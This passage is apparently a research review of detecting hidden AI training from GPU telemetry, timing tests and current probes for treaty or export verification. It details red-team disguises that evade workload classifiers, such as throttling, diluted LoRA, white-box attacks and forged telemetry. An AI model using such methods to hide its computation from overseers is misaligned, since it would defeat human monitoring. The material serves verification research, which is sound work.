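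β also limits only the amount of hidden computation, not its type. An operator could declare the correct number of operations but describe training as inference, and the energy total would match the declaration. The formula uses only total energy over the period, so it ignores how power rises and falls from moment to moment. That pattern can carry information about the type of work, and Kimpson and colleagues use it in their separate study of data center power to recognize training by its rhythm.

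## Accuracy measured when nobody is trying to hide

Researchers first tested workload classifiers on honest workloads and often reported accuracies above 90%. The figures come from three tasks that people often run together:

- telling AI from other computing, such as a physics simulation or cryptocurrency mining
- telling training from inference
- telling which model is running

Enforcing rules that restrict training requires telling it from inference, but many of the published accuracy figures are for identifying which model is running, a task that interests supercomputer managers and people trying to steal trade secrets. A classifier that does well at that task won't necessarily do well at the other, because it can learn to tell two image networks apart without ever seeing data from a chip that is serving users.

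### Which model is running

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* to help managers of shared computers match hardware to jobs. They ran 3,430 jobs on an MIT supercomputer with Nvidia V100 chips and took seven readings from each chip, including utilization, memory use, temperature and power, about nine times a second. Every job trained one of 26 neural networks, and the classifier had to identify which one from one minute of readings.

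Guessing at random would be right about 4% of the time. The best classifier, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was right 93.0% of the time on a minute from the middle of a job. On the first minute, the best method was right only 83.2% of the time, possibly because loading and preparing data looks much the same whatever network the job uses.

The winning random forest used 28 numbers per trace, describing how much each of the seven readings varied and how they varied together. Shuffling the samples within a trace would leave these numbers unchanged, so the classifier did not use the rhythm of training steps.

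Every job in the data set was AI training, so the result does not show that a classifier can tell AI from other computing, though Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence of that. Nor does it show that a classifier can tell training from inference. The result does matter for privacy, because it suggests that even slow telemetry can reveal something about a model's design. Nine of the 26 classes the classifier had to tell apart were variants of a single image network, U-Net. Rahman and Tajdari describe chip telemetry as content-agnostic because it gives no access to weights, data or training settings.

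Performance counters provide more detail. These are circuits on the chip that count events, such as bytes loaded from memory, during each kernel (a small program that carries out one operation). *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used them to check models during inference. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it reads 24 counters per kernel and separates families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy.

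The project's published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, has a somewhat different purpose, which is to test claims that a model has at least, or at most, a certain size. It looks for a model that would break the claim but still fit the counters. A customer could use it to check whether a cloud company had quietly substituted a smaller model. The tests cover GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three types of GPU, with claimed sizes 25% below and 25% above the true one. To test the minimum-size check, the code records the generation of only two tokens. The method seems to compare counts with what a model's dimensions imply, rather than learn from examples, so it wouldn't need separate training and test data. The 87–93% figure describes inference alone.

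Reading Wave's counters also slows the job being measured. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long while the measuring tool is running. A verifier might accept this for a spot check, but not for continuous monitoring.

Sensors outside the chip can pick up details of its workload without slowing it down. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimeters of a GPU's power cable and sampled the field 47,000 times a second during inference. Different operations draw different amounts of current, and the chip briefly idles between them, so the trace divides into recognizable segments.

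Maia and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 networks and tested it on a separate set, which included 64 randomly generated ones. On an Nvidia Titan V, it assigned 96.8% of the samples to the right operation. For 40 of 64 test networks, the reconstructed sequence of operations was exactly right. They also reconstructed seven well-known image networks from their traces and trained the copies, which performed about as well as the originals.

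Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, moved the sensor much farther away. They report that their system, ModelSpy, recovers complete architectures from several meters away by picking up a GPU's electromagnetic leakage with an antenna. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* gives its best-case accuracy in reconstructing layers as 97.6%. Gargiulo and Kulp list other side-channel attacks that recover a model's weights or reconstruct users' text. An inspector who brought such a sensor into a data center could therefore learn much more than whether the chips were training.

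Maia and colleagues observed only inference, and they note that their method could not detect operations unique to training. The probe Gargiulo and Kulp used, which also senses the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables, can detect one such operation, the optimizer update.

### Training against inference

There is less evidence on telling training from inference, the distinction that rules about training require. Rahman and Tajdari cite POLCA, a 2023 study of power use across Microsoft's Azure cloud, which found systematic differences between the two. Its evidence is useful because it comes from a working fleet rather than a laboratory. Among the studies that also test disguises, Gargiulo and Kulp separated honest training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models their classifier had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 100% on new honest runs when they had training data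 from the same type of GPU.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, tests whether changes in power draw over time can identify the training of large language models. The experimenters took high-frequency readings from a single GPU as it trained and ran models from the Llama and Qwen families. They also recorded it training two older networks, BERT, which processes language, and ResNet-50, which classifies images.

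They then divided the power traces into windows and built a one-class verifier, which learns what a single kind of work looks like and measures how far any new trace is from it. Its only examples were of Llama training. Qwen training came out close to Llama training even though it was not among the examples. Inference and ResNet-50 training were farther away, and BERT training fell near the boundary.

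Leaving out the whole Qwen family made this a fairly demanding test, and the verifier did well on it. But ResNet-50 training also consists of forward passes, backward passes and updates, so the verifier had learned to recognize the training of language models like Llama, not training in general. The distances also don't translate directly into an error rate, which would depend on where the verifier set the boundary and how many borderline workloads it encountered.

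This method would suit an inspector who wanted to confirm that a declared training run had taken place. It is less suited to finding hidden training, because it classifies any sufficiently unfamiliar workload as something else. An operator could avoid suspicion by changing a training run enough that it no longer resembled the Llama examples.

### Why the scores run high

In most of these tests, the correct answer is one of a few categories the classifier was trained on. Tang and colleagues' classifier always had to choose among 26 networks, and it had been trained on examples of all of them. A real data center also runs programs that nobody has recorded, and a classifier without a category for them has to assign them to one of its existing categories.

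A few common types of work can also dominate the average. About 75% of the samples in Maia and colleagues' Titan V test came from convolutions, the main operation in many image networks, so a classifier that labeled every sample as a convolution would have scored about 75%. Their classifier did much better overall, but it correctly identified only 51% of the samples from the sigmoid, a rarer operation. A classifier can likewise have a high average accuracy and still detect training poorly.

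Labeling whole traces also makes the task easier. The experimenter runs one job on an otherwise idle chip and gives the entire recording one label. Real machines start and stop jobs, wait for data and sometimes run several jobs at once. Maia and colleagues added unrelated work to the same GPU, and accuracy fell below 50% once that work used roughly half of the chip's capacity. A single label is also a poor fit for reinforcement learning, because each run mixes training with long stretches of inference.

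Test data may also be too similar to training data. Tang and colleagues' jobs often used several GPUs, and each GPU produced its own trace with the same label. One version of their data set has 18,238 traces, or about five per job. They used 80% for training and 20% for testing, but they don't describe keeping all of a job's traces on the same side. If they split the traces at random, a test trace from a five-GPU job had a 99.8% chance of having at least one other trace from that job in the training data. The classifier could then have succeeded partly by recognizing the job instead of the network, because a job's GPUs probably had similar memory use and temperatures.

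Changing the hardware can lower accuracy even when the workload stays the same. Maia and colleagues trained their classifier on data from six graphics cards, then repeated the test, each time leaving a different card out of the training data.

| Card tested | Accuracy with the card in the training data | Accuracy with the card left out |
|---|---|---|
| GTX-960 | 96.5% | 61.3% |
| MSI-1060 | 88.6% | 77.4% |
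| MSI-1070 | 93.4% | 83.4% |
| MSI-1080 | 91.7% | 87.1% |
| EVGA-1080 | 95.8% | 93.2% |
| GTX-1080 | 95.2% | 93.9% |

The three 1080 cards lost the least, presumably because the training data still included two similar cards. The GTX-960 had no similar card in the training data and lost 35 percentage points. In a separate test, Maia and colleagues trained a classifier on one GTX-1080 and tested it on another in a different computer, where it was 94.5% accurate. A verifier therefore probably doesn't need recordings from every individual chip, but it does need them from each chip model or a similar one. It might also need new recordings after software updates, because Maia and colleagues held the software constant throughout and warn that an upgrade could change the signal.

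A verifier with enough time and access could fix most of these problems by recording more kinds of work, keeping related traces together and testing on new hardware. This would give a better estimate of accuracy on honest workloads.

That estimate is useful even to a verifier who expects cheating. A cheater can always leave a job undisguised, so a classifier's detection rate against the cheater's best option can't be higher than its rate for honest training. A verifier can therefore discard a classifier that fails on honest jobs without testing any disguises. If a classifier succeeds on a well-designed test, the channel carries enough information to identify the workload when no one disguises it.

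That information may come from features that an operator could easily change. A classifier trained on undisguised jobs uses whatever features separate its examples, whether AI training requires those features or just usually has them. Either kind can produce the same high score, and only a test with altered workloads would show which kind the classifier depends on.

### The precedent of covert cryptomining

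Researchers faced an earlier version of this problem with cryptocurrency mining, which involves repeating a calculation in the hope of earning digital money. Some people mine secretly on other people's computers. Gangwal and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, trained classifiers to recognize mining from hardware performance counters (the "HPC" in the title). Others have used side channels. Gargiulo and Kulp cite MagTracer, a 2023 system that detects mining on hijacked GPUs from their magnetic leakage.

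Detecting miners is easier than telling training from inference in one respect, because a miner repeats much the same calculation all day, while training and inference share most of their operations. Even so, Rahman and Tajdari report that Gangwal and colleagues predicted miners might escape detection by holding back their work, which would reduce their profit.

That slowdown may not deter even a miner, who isn't paying for the machine or the electricity and can make money at any speed. It is probably a weaker deterrent for someone training a model, because training at half speed only delays the finished model, while mining at half speed permanently loses half of each hour's expected income.

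## Red-team tests of classifiers that read chip telemetry

Gangwal and colleagues only predicted that a miner could hide by holding back work. A red team can test such a prediction by playing the cheater and trying to beat the monitor. Rahman and Tajdari did this for AI training. They built a classifier, devised disguises against it, retrained it on recordings of those disguises and looked for new ones, for five rounds in all. Their starting classifier, trained only on honest jobs, detected less than 40% of the training in seven of the nine families of disguise they tried in the first two rounds.

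### Nine counters and 1,404 runs

The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips report through NVML, the company's monitoring library. They cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. Rahman and Tajdari collected them once a second, a rate that doesn't measurably slow the job.

They then cut each recording into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long for the main results, and computed 166 features for each window. Of these, 117 are plain statistics, such as the average or spread of one reading. Others measure rhythm, such as how closely the power draw matches its own values from a few seconds earlier. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window as training or not.

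The recordings come from nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center GPU. They cover 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs. The recordings took about 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of five minutes of GPU time per run. No run used more than eight GPUs.

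### Five rounds of attack and repair

The disguises belong to 20 families in six classes: manipulating how busy the chip looks, reducing memory use, mimicking other kinds of work, passing training off as inference, spreading it over several GPUs, and exploiting white-box access. The table gives detection rates for three versions of the classifier. Each range runs from the rate for the most successful disguise to the rate for the least successful.

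| Round | Disguises | Classifier trained on honest jobs only | Classifier in force when the disguise appeared | Classifier retrained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulated utilization | 6–96% | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory, mimicry | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training passed off as inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combined methods | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
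| 4, several GPUs | Distributed training | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box | Not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The honest-only classifier's accuracy on honest jobs did not predict how well it would detect disguised training. It correctly classified 97.6% of honest jobs of a kind it had never seen, but the three disguises in Round 1 cut its detection rate to 6%, 11% and 96%. It detected none of the training hidden by one Round 2 disguise, and little more than half of the training in Round 3.

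In every round, retraining the classifier on some recordings of a disguise enabled it to catch all the training in other recordings of the same disguise. The classifier also got better at catching training under disguises it had not seen.

The fourth column shows what a verifier's already installed classifier would have caught when a new disguise first appeared. In Round 3, the classifier in force had already been trained on two rounds of disguises, yet it caught only 48–57% of the new ones, slightly less than the honest-only version. The classifier in force in Round 4 did much better.

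In Round 5, Rahman and Tajdari let the attacker examine the internals of the Round 4 classifier and design jobs to exploit its weaknesses. The most successful job evaded the classifier 94% of the time.

### What the headline figures measure

Rahman and Tajdari's best-known figure is the classifier's 98.2% accuracy across all the honest and disguised jobs. They kept all the windows from each run together, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had trained on. But it did train on other runs with the same disguises, so the figure applies to a verifier who already has recordings of every disguise in use.

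In this test the classifier detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows, so a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms daily. A verifier would have to combine results from many windows before accusing anyone.

The **95.2%** is the average detection rate in a leave-one-strategy-out test, where the classifier trains on honest jobs and the other families of disguise and is then tested on the family left out. It covers the 18 families that don't rely on white-box access. Including the two white-box families lowers the average to **92.2%**. Every window in this test shows training, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

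The ends of the 43–87% range are the results for the two white-box families. The retrained classifier detected 42.6% of diluted LoRA training and 87.4% of diluted full training. These figures are averages over three and eight variants, respectively, so the most successful variant in each family may have evaded detection more often than the average suggests.

Gargiulo and Kulp mix up these figures, giving 98.2% as the average over unseen strategies when that average is 92.2%. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites only the 98% figure.

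The averages also count every family equally, including five that barely worked as disguises. Even the honest-only classifier caught at least 96% of the training in those five, and leaving them out lowers the 92.2% average to 89.6%. A cheater also needs only one disguise that works. A simple one from Round 1, made without knowledge of the classifier, got 41% of its training past a classifier that had learned from other disguises.

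### What restored detection

In the first two rounds, Rahman and Tajdari repaired the classifier just by retraining it on the new disguises. In response to round 3, they added new features. One is cumulative energy, based on their argument that training on a token takes more energy than serving one. Another measures how closely power draw and memory activity rise and fall together. A cheater can change either reading, but it is harder to change both and keep their usual relationship.

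After the white-box attacks, the researchers added features that track how a job's memory use grows and how soon it levels off. They also recorded more honest inference on data center chips, using models similar in size to those in the disguised training, which gave the classifier better examples of what the disguises were imitating. Because they made both changes at once, the results don't show how much each contributed.

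The memory features may work less well outside the laboratory. They include the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds, which is a sizable part of a run that lasts a few minutes. If those 30 seconds begin when the job does, a verifier who connects to a run weeks after it started can't measure that change.

Disguises that used several GPUs were the least successful. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the training in each of the four multi-GPU families, even when that family was left out of its training data. A cheater has to hide the signs of synchronization on every GPU. Rahman and Tajdari believe the classifier learned to recognize the traffic of sharded training.

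None of the nine counters measures traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in a server. The classifier presumably detected that traffic indirectly, perhaps through changes in power draw while the GPUs waited for each other.

The test was also fairly easy. The collection contains 224 honest runs of multi-GPU training, and the four families form two closely related pairs, so when one family was left out, a similar one remained in the classifier's training data. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because the servers communicate heavily, but they did not test this. Low-communication training methods would weaken that expectation.

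### Whether the defender has the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", and their results offer some support for this. Before the white-box round, the lowest detection rate for an unseen disguise rose from 59% in Round 1 to 98% in Round 4, which suggests that training on some disguises helps classifiers detect others. Some of the later disguises were weak, though, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

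Large training runs last for weeks, which also helps the defender. Suppose the classifier flags 42.6% of the windows from a disguised run and 3.06% of those from permitted work. An hour contains 120 half-minute windows, so the disguised run would produce about 51 flags and the permitted work about four, a difference a verifier would easily notice. But this assumes that the flags are spread evenly across variants of the disguise. If the classifier nearly always catches one variant and nearly always misses another, the cheater will use the one it misses, and more hours of observation won't help much.

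The order of moves in the experiment also favored the defender. In each round, Rahman and Tajdari invented a disguise, recorded it, labeled the recordings as training and retrained the classifier on them. A real cheater would not hand over labeled recordings. The verifier would have to learn about the disguise from its own red team, an inspection or an informant, and rely on its existing classifier until then.

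In the white-box round, the attacker studied the Round 4 classifier, and Rahman and Tajdari then tested a retrained classifier on the resulting attacks. Nobody who knew the retrained classifier tried to evade it. An attacker who knew the Round 4 version brought detection as low as 6%, so the 43–87% range is probably too optimistic for an adaptive adversary who knows the retrained one. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether an attacker with white-box access can always win, and call for more rounds to find out.

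They call this kind of access a "disaster scenario", equivalent to stealing the classifier from the regulator. The LessWrong essay *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* objects that countries in a treaty would need to inspect the classifier anyway, so a cheater would have its details from the start.

Even the tests on unseen disguises were only partly blind. Recordings from the left-out family were kept out of the training data, but Rahman and Tajdari had already learned from that family when they chose the features. A verifier facing a new disguise would not have that knowledge.

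The range of attacks was also narrow. Rahman and Tajdari wrote all the disguises by hand in PyTorch, a common AI framework. They did not rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chip, though doing so would give a cheater finer control. A government could put a much larger team on the problem.

Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test serving many users at once, which is the biggest gap in their set of permitted workloads. A company with a large chatbot business would most naturally hide its training among this kind of work. Without that test, nobody knows how often the classifier would wrongly flag a busy chatbot service, or how well it would find training inside one.

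The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than theirs. A defender with many recorded disguises can catch most new ones from an attacker who doesn't know the classifier, at least in small jobs. These conditions fit an ordinary cloud tenant better than a government that runs its own data centers.

### Forged readings

These results also all assume that the operator has not forged or replayed the telemetry. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

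To rule this out, Rahman and Tajdari require three hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning protections in the chip or its firmware that hold even against the chip's owner:

- **A tamper-resistant read path.** The monitoring program has to get the counter values from a protected part of the system, so that the operator's software can't change them on the way.
- **An authenticated channel.** The chip signs its readings with a key stored in hardware. Each report also includes a fresh random number, which prevents the operator from sending an old recording.
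- **Secure boot of the monitor.** The machine checks that it is running the approved monitoring program and classifier. Otherwise, the operator could substitute a version that labels everything as inference.

The three depend on one another. For example, a signature shows which chip sent a reading, but not whether the reading was true before the chip signed it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares 20 hardware-based ways to govern AI. Adapting chips' existing counters was the cheapest way to measure on-chip computation, but Ansari judged it the weakest against a cheater because the counters were designed for debugging and are exposed through firmware. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to build dedicated on-chip metering, and getting it into enough data centers would take another four years. Signing the existing readings might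 take less time, but chips already in use could need replacing if their firmware can't support it.

According to Ansari, the H100 has keys built in during manufacturing, checks its firmware when it starts and can produce signed reports about its state. But these protections did not yet cover jobs that use several GPUs together, which would exclude any large training run. Monfared and colleagues add that researchers have broken related protections at low cost, and that Nvidia does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks.

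Nvidia says its commercial monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program on the host computer to send telemetry to the company's cloud. The chip separately signs evidence that it is genuine and has approved, unaltered firmware. The service checks this evidence daily or on demand, and only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia does not describe any signature on the utilization or power readings, so a chip could pass the check while the host reported false telemetry.

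In November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs will have to use the service, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The rule is meant to enforce export controls by proving which chips a company has and where they are. It could make it normal for a chip maker to monitor its customers' hardware, but it doesn't require anyone to prove what the chips are computing.

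### Sensors outside the chip

A verifier could avoid the problem of forged counters by taking its own measurements. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version of this, using a smart plug to measure a desktop computer's electricity use during 49 jobs. In honest jobs, the reading at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported, so the chip's power counter seems accurate when nobody interferes with it.

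Some disguises also made the computer's main processor work much harder, which the plug could detect but the GPU's counters could not. In those jobs, the parts of the computer other than the GPU drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts in honest AI and scientific work. A monitor that combined both measurements might therefore catch disguises that telemetry alone would miss, although a cheater who knew about the plug could try to reduce the extra load.

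According to the proposal for Rahman's follow-up project, posted on the research funding site Manifund, weaknesses in Nvidia's software, and in any operating system that runs alongside the job, could let a cheater insert false readings. The project would rerun the earlier experiments on six RTX 3090 graphics cards surrounded by a thermal camera, microphones, temperature sensors, magnetic sensors and a coil that measures current. The sensors and recording equipment cost about $1,260, less than a quarter of the price of the six cards.

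The proposal has no results yet. Even good results might not carry over to a data center, because the RTX 3090 is a consumer card. In the telemetry study, a classifier trained on one consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data center GPUs. Heat and sound would also be harder to attribute to a particular chip in a room with thousands of them.

### Timing the answers of an untrusted chip

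Monfared and colleagues consider a verifier who trusts neither the host computer nor the GPU and has no sensor of its own. The verifier sends the GPU a task of known difficulty, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late. They tested four kinds of task:

- **Proof of work.** The chip tries one input after another until a calculation gives a result below a set target. Luck makes the times vary widely, so the verifier needs many samples.
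- **A verifiable delay function.** The chip performs a long chain of calculations that it can't do out of order, which makes the times more predictable.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The chip multiplies large matrices, using the same specialized circuits that do most of the work in AI models.
- **A memory test.** The verifier fills much of the chip's memory with random data and later asks, at an unpredictable moment, for a calculation that depends on it.

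The proof-of-work tests were run on the small T4 GPU. Answers took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and a model with 7 billion parameters delayed them more than one with 1.1 billion. Matrix multiplication on an H100 showed a similar pattern.

The memory test gave the clearest signal. Monfared and colleagues placed 60 GB of random data on an H100. When they moved the data to the host computer's memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A 72-billion-parameter model also caused a visible delay, because it left too little memory on the chip for all the test data.

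These methods also interfere with permitted work. The three tasks that test computation ran continuously, which raised power use and slowed the language models. The memory test hardly affected power use or speed, but it took up 60 GB, three-quarters of the memory on a standard 80 GB H100, and a company serving a large model would normally need that space.

Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way to detect training, but Monfared and colleagues tested it against language models doing inference. A late answer shows that a chip is busy or its memory is full, which either training or inference could cause. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for raising an alarm or measure how often their tests would miss hidden work or wrongly flag permitted work. The tests also can't distinguish between two chips of the same model, so an answer doesn't prove which chip did the task. The approach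 is better suited to checking that chips are idle, as a treaty might require during a pause, than to enforcing a rule that permits inference and restricts training.

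## Tests with current probes the operator does not control

A verifier who doesn't trust a chip's own readings can instead measure the current going into the chip. Two studies from 2026 did this with a coil around a GPU's power cable. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp published a classifier that tells training from inference. In November, Tom Kimpson published *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which describes a monitor that raises an alarm when the current looks unlike the operator's declared work. Both methods caught most of the disguised training, but neither study tested a cheater who knew the finished detector and designed a disguise to beat it.

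### What a coil around the cable can measure

The device, a Rogowski coil, is a flexible loop of wound wire without an iron core. It opens, so a technician can put it around a cable without cutting or unplugging anything. When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around the cable changes too, which produces a voltage in the coil:

voltage = M × rate of change of the current,

where M is a constant that depends on how the coil is wound. A circuit adds up this voltage over time to recover the rises and falls of the current.

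A steady current produces no voltage in the coil, so the coil can't measure average power. A GPU drawing a steady 300 watts would look the same as one drawing a steady 600. The coil therefore can't supply the energy totals that a verifier would need to bound the amount of hidden computation.

The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used has the advantage of speed. It responds to fluctuations from 34 cycles per second to 30 million, whereas Rahman and Tajdari read the chip's telemetry once a second. A training step that repeats every second is too slow for the probe to follow directly, but it still shows up because the fast fluctuations get stronger and weaker as the step moves from one phase to the next.

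Unlike telemetry, the coil's signal goes straight to a recorder the verifier owns, so the operator's software can affect the reading only by changing what the chip does.

Physical tampering is still possible. Both studies measured the current in the GPU's auxiliary supply cable, and Kimpson notes that his probe missed the current the GPU drew through its slot in the computer. Baker and colleagues say inspectors might have to look for hidden power cables. They suggest putting the sensors in tamper-evident packaging and checking the measured power against the facility's cooling equipment and heat output.

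They also think precise measurement might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean millions of sensors. The H200 in these studies was a plug-in card with its own power cable, but many GPUs in large clusters draw power through a shared board and have no cable to clamp. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring individual chips might require redesigning the server to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply. A verifier could instead use one sensor per rack and accept larger errors.

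### Disguised training on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a single H200 for five seconds at a time, taking about 10 million readings a second. For each of 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, they recorded inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation ten times each. Another 250 recordings covered an idle chip and non-AI work such as sorting and copying data, which brought the honest traces to 930.

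The classifier reduces each trace to 30 numbers. Most describe how the fluctuations in current divide between low and high frequencies, and none depends on the absolute size of the current. One random forest decides whether the chip is doing AI work, and another decides whether that work is training. On models left out of its training data, the classifier labeled 97% of the traces correctly, compared with 55% for labeling every trace as training.

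A verifier probably wouldn't need an expensive recorder. Nearly all the signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still 94.6% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

However, the inference in these tests was much simpler than in a real service. It consisted of looped prefill-style forward passes with fixed batches and no decode. The 97% figure therefore shows that the classifier can distinguish a forward pass alone from one followed by a backward pass and an update, but not how often it would wrongly flag a service answering many users at once.

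Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 traces of disguised training, ten for each combination of model and disguise. The four disguises were splitting up the optimizer update, throttling the chip, diluting training with inference, and diluting LoRA with inference. The table shows the share of training traces that the classifier caught, with 95% intervals that reflect the variation among the 17 models.

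| Disguise | Classifier trained on honest jobs only | Also trained on the other disguises | Trained on every disguise, tested on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Split optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

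Splitting the update did not hide the training. Throttling and dilution sometimes evaded the honest-only classifier, but they stopped working once it had trained on other disguises, so training on one disguise helped it detect another. Diluted LoRA was much harder to detect. The difficulty seems to have been the unfamiliar disguise rather than the unfamiliar model, because the classifier did far better on new models once it had trained on diluted LoRA (last column).

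In Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry tests, the retrained classifier caught a similar disguise 42.6% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp compare the two results and conclude that the faster probe appears to make such disguises substantially harder. The comparison probably overstates the probe's advantage, because the telemetry disguise was a white-box attack, while the disguises in the probe study weren't designed against any particular classifier.

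The 28–69% loss of training speed depended on both the model and the disguise. For diluted LoRA, it ranged from 34% on GPT-OSS 20B to 69% on Qwen3 4B. These figures compare the disguised job with an honest full fine-tune. Ordinary LoRA is faster than a full fine-tune, so a cheater who would have used LoRA anyway loses more speed than these figures show.

LoRA may also make training less effective, though Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure this. It restricts which changes training can make to a model, so the disguise that worked best is poorly suited to pre-training a frontier model and better suited to adapting an existing one.

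### A rule built for one disguise

Diluted LoRA worked because its optimizer update took up only about 1% of each five-second trace, or roughly 50 milliseconds. The classifier's 30 numbers describe the trace as a whole, so such a short event barely changed them.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. During an update, the fluctuations in the chip's current become weaker for a moment. The rule finds the weakest 20 milliseconds in a trace and calculates

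depth of dip = 1 − (strength in those 20 milliseconds ÷ typical strength).

If the strength is usually 10 and falls to 3.2, the depth is 0.68, which was typical of diluted LoRA. The rule changes a trace's label from inference to training if the dip is deep enough and consists mostly of low frequencies. The frequency condition is meant to exclude idle or throttled chips, which also produce dips but with a different mix of frequencies.

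With this rule, the classifier trained on the other disguises caught at least 98% of diluted LoRA. The researchers set the required depth so that the rule would flag none of their honest recordings. On honest recordings held back from that step, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points. At one trace every five seconds, that would mean 18 more false alarms an hour on each chip doing only permitted work.

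It is unclear whether the rule would still work against the next disguise. It might, because it tests for the weight update, which no disguise can eliminate.

The random forest had not trained on diluted LoRA, but its designers had studied that disguise before they wrote the rule, so the 98% does not measure how well it detects a disguise they had not seen. A cheater who knew the rule would try to make the update less distinctive, and nobody has tested how well that would work. Gargiulo and Kulp call for a search for disguises that are harder to detect yet keep the flexibility of full fine-tuning.

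Decode, like the optimizer update, spends most of its time moving data through memory. An honest service that switches between prefill and decode might also produce dips that the rule wrongly counts as updates. The depth setting does not account for this because the recordings contain no decode.

The rule also requires the trace to contain an update, as every trace in these recordings did. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each batch took about 6.2 seconds in the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. About a fifth of five-second traces from such a run would contain no update. This matters little if the verifier records continuously, but it would weaken spot checks.

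### Training alongside paying customers

The throughput reductions overstate the loss to a company whose customers pay for the inference. Such a company can mix training and inference on one chip by time-sharing, where the two take turns, or by co-location, where they run at the same time.

Engineers already run training on chips that are serving users, to save money. *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with LoRA fine-tuning. Companies buy enough chips for their busiest moments, so much of the capacity is idle the rest of the time. In a twenty-minute record from a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix, the average load was about 60% of capacity, and the same pattern appeared throughout six months of data.

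The forward pass of LoRA fine-tuning is the same computation as prefill, except that the chip has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass. DeltaServe therefore processes training examples in the same batches as users' requests. The backward pass runs as a separate process that gives way whenever users' requests need the chip. On the Nutanix data, DeltaServe met all its response-time targets and fine-tuned about 40% faster than a setup that reserved a separate GPU for fine-tuning, without using more hardware.

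For a company like this, mixing training with inference costs little and may save money, but it could train only with the capacity its customers left unused. If honest companies widely adopt mixed workloads, they also become harder to treat as suspicious. A verifier who found signs of training on a serving chip would have to determine whether the training was a small, permitted fine-tune or part of something larger.

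### Matching a job to its declaration

Kimpson's signature check learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it doesn't need to recognize training. The idea comes from Scher and Thiergart, who proposed giving inspectors temporary access to an operator's code. Inspectors would record approved jobs during that access, and later measurements would have to match one of the recordings.

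They expected such recordings to make cheating harder. A state could probably imitate inference in general at a modest cost, but imitating a particular job on a particular machine would require matching a much more specific pattern.

Kimpson tested the approach on an H200 with a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or disguised in one of five ways: time-sharing, co-location, jitter, padding and a cap on the chip's power. He recorded 23.4 hours of current in total.

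The check uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits a set of examples at random. An example unlike the others tends to be alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 short windows of declared work. He then scored another 340 windows of declared decode and idling, and set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of them would exceed it.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including those from all five disguises, although it was built without any examples of training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden by time-sharing, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

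Some of these results are weaker than they sound. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already active when the training began, and Kimpson counted those episodes as detected. The continuous test covered only one disguise, time-sharing. Kimpson measured detection of the other disguises on recordings he had used while developing the method.

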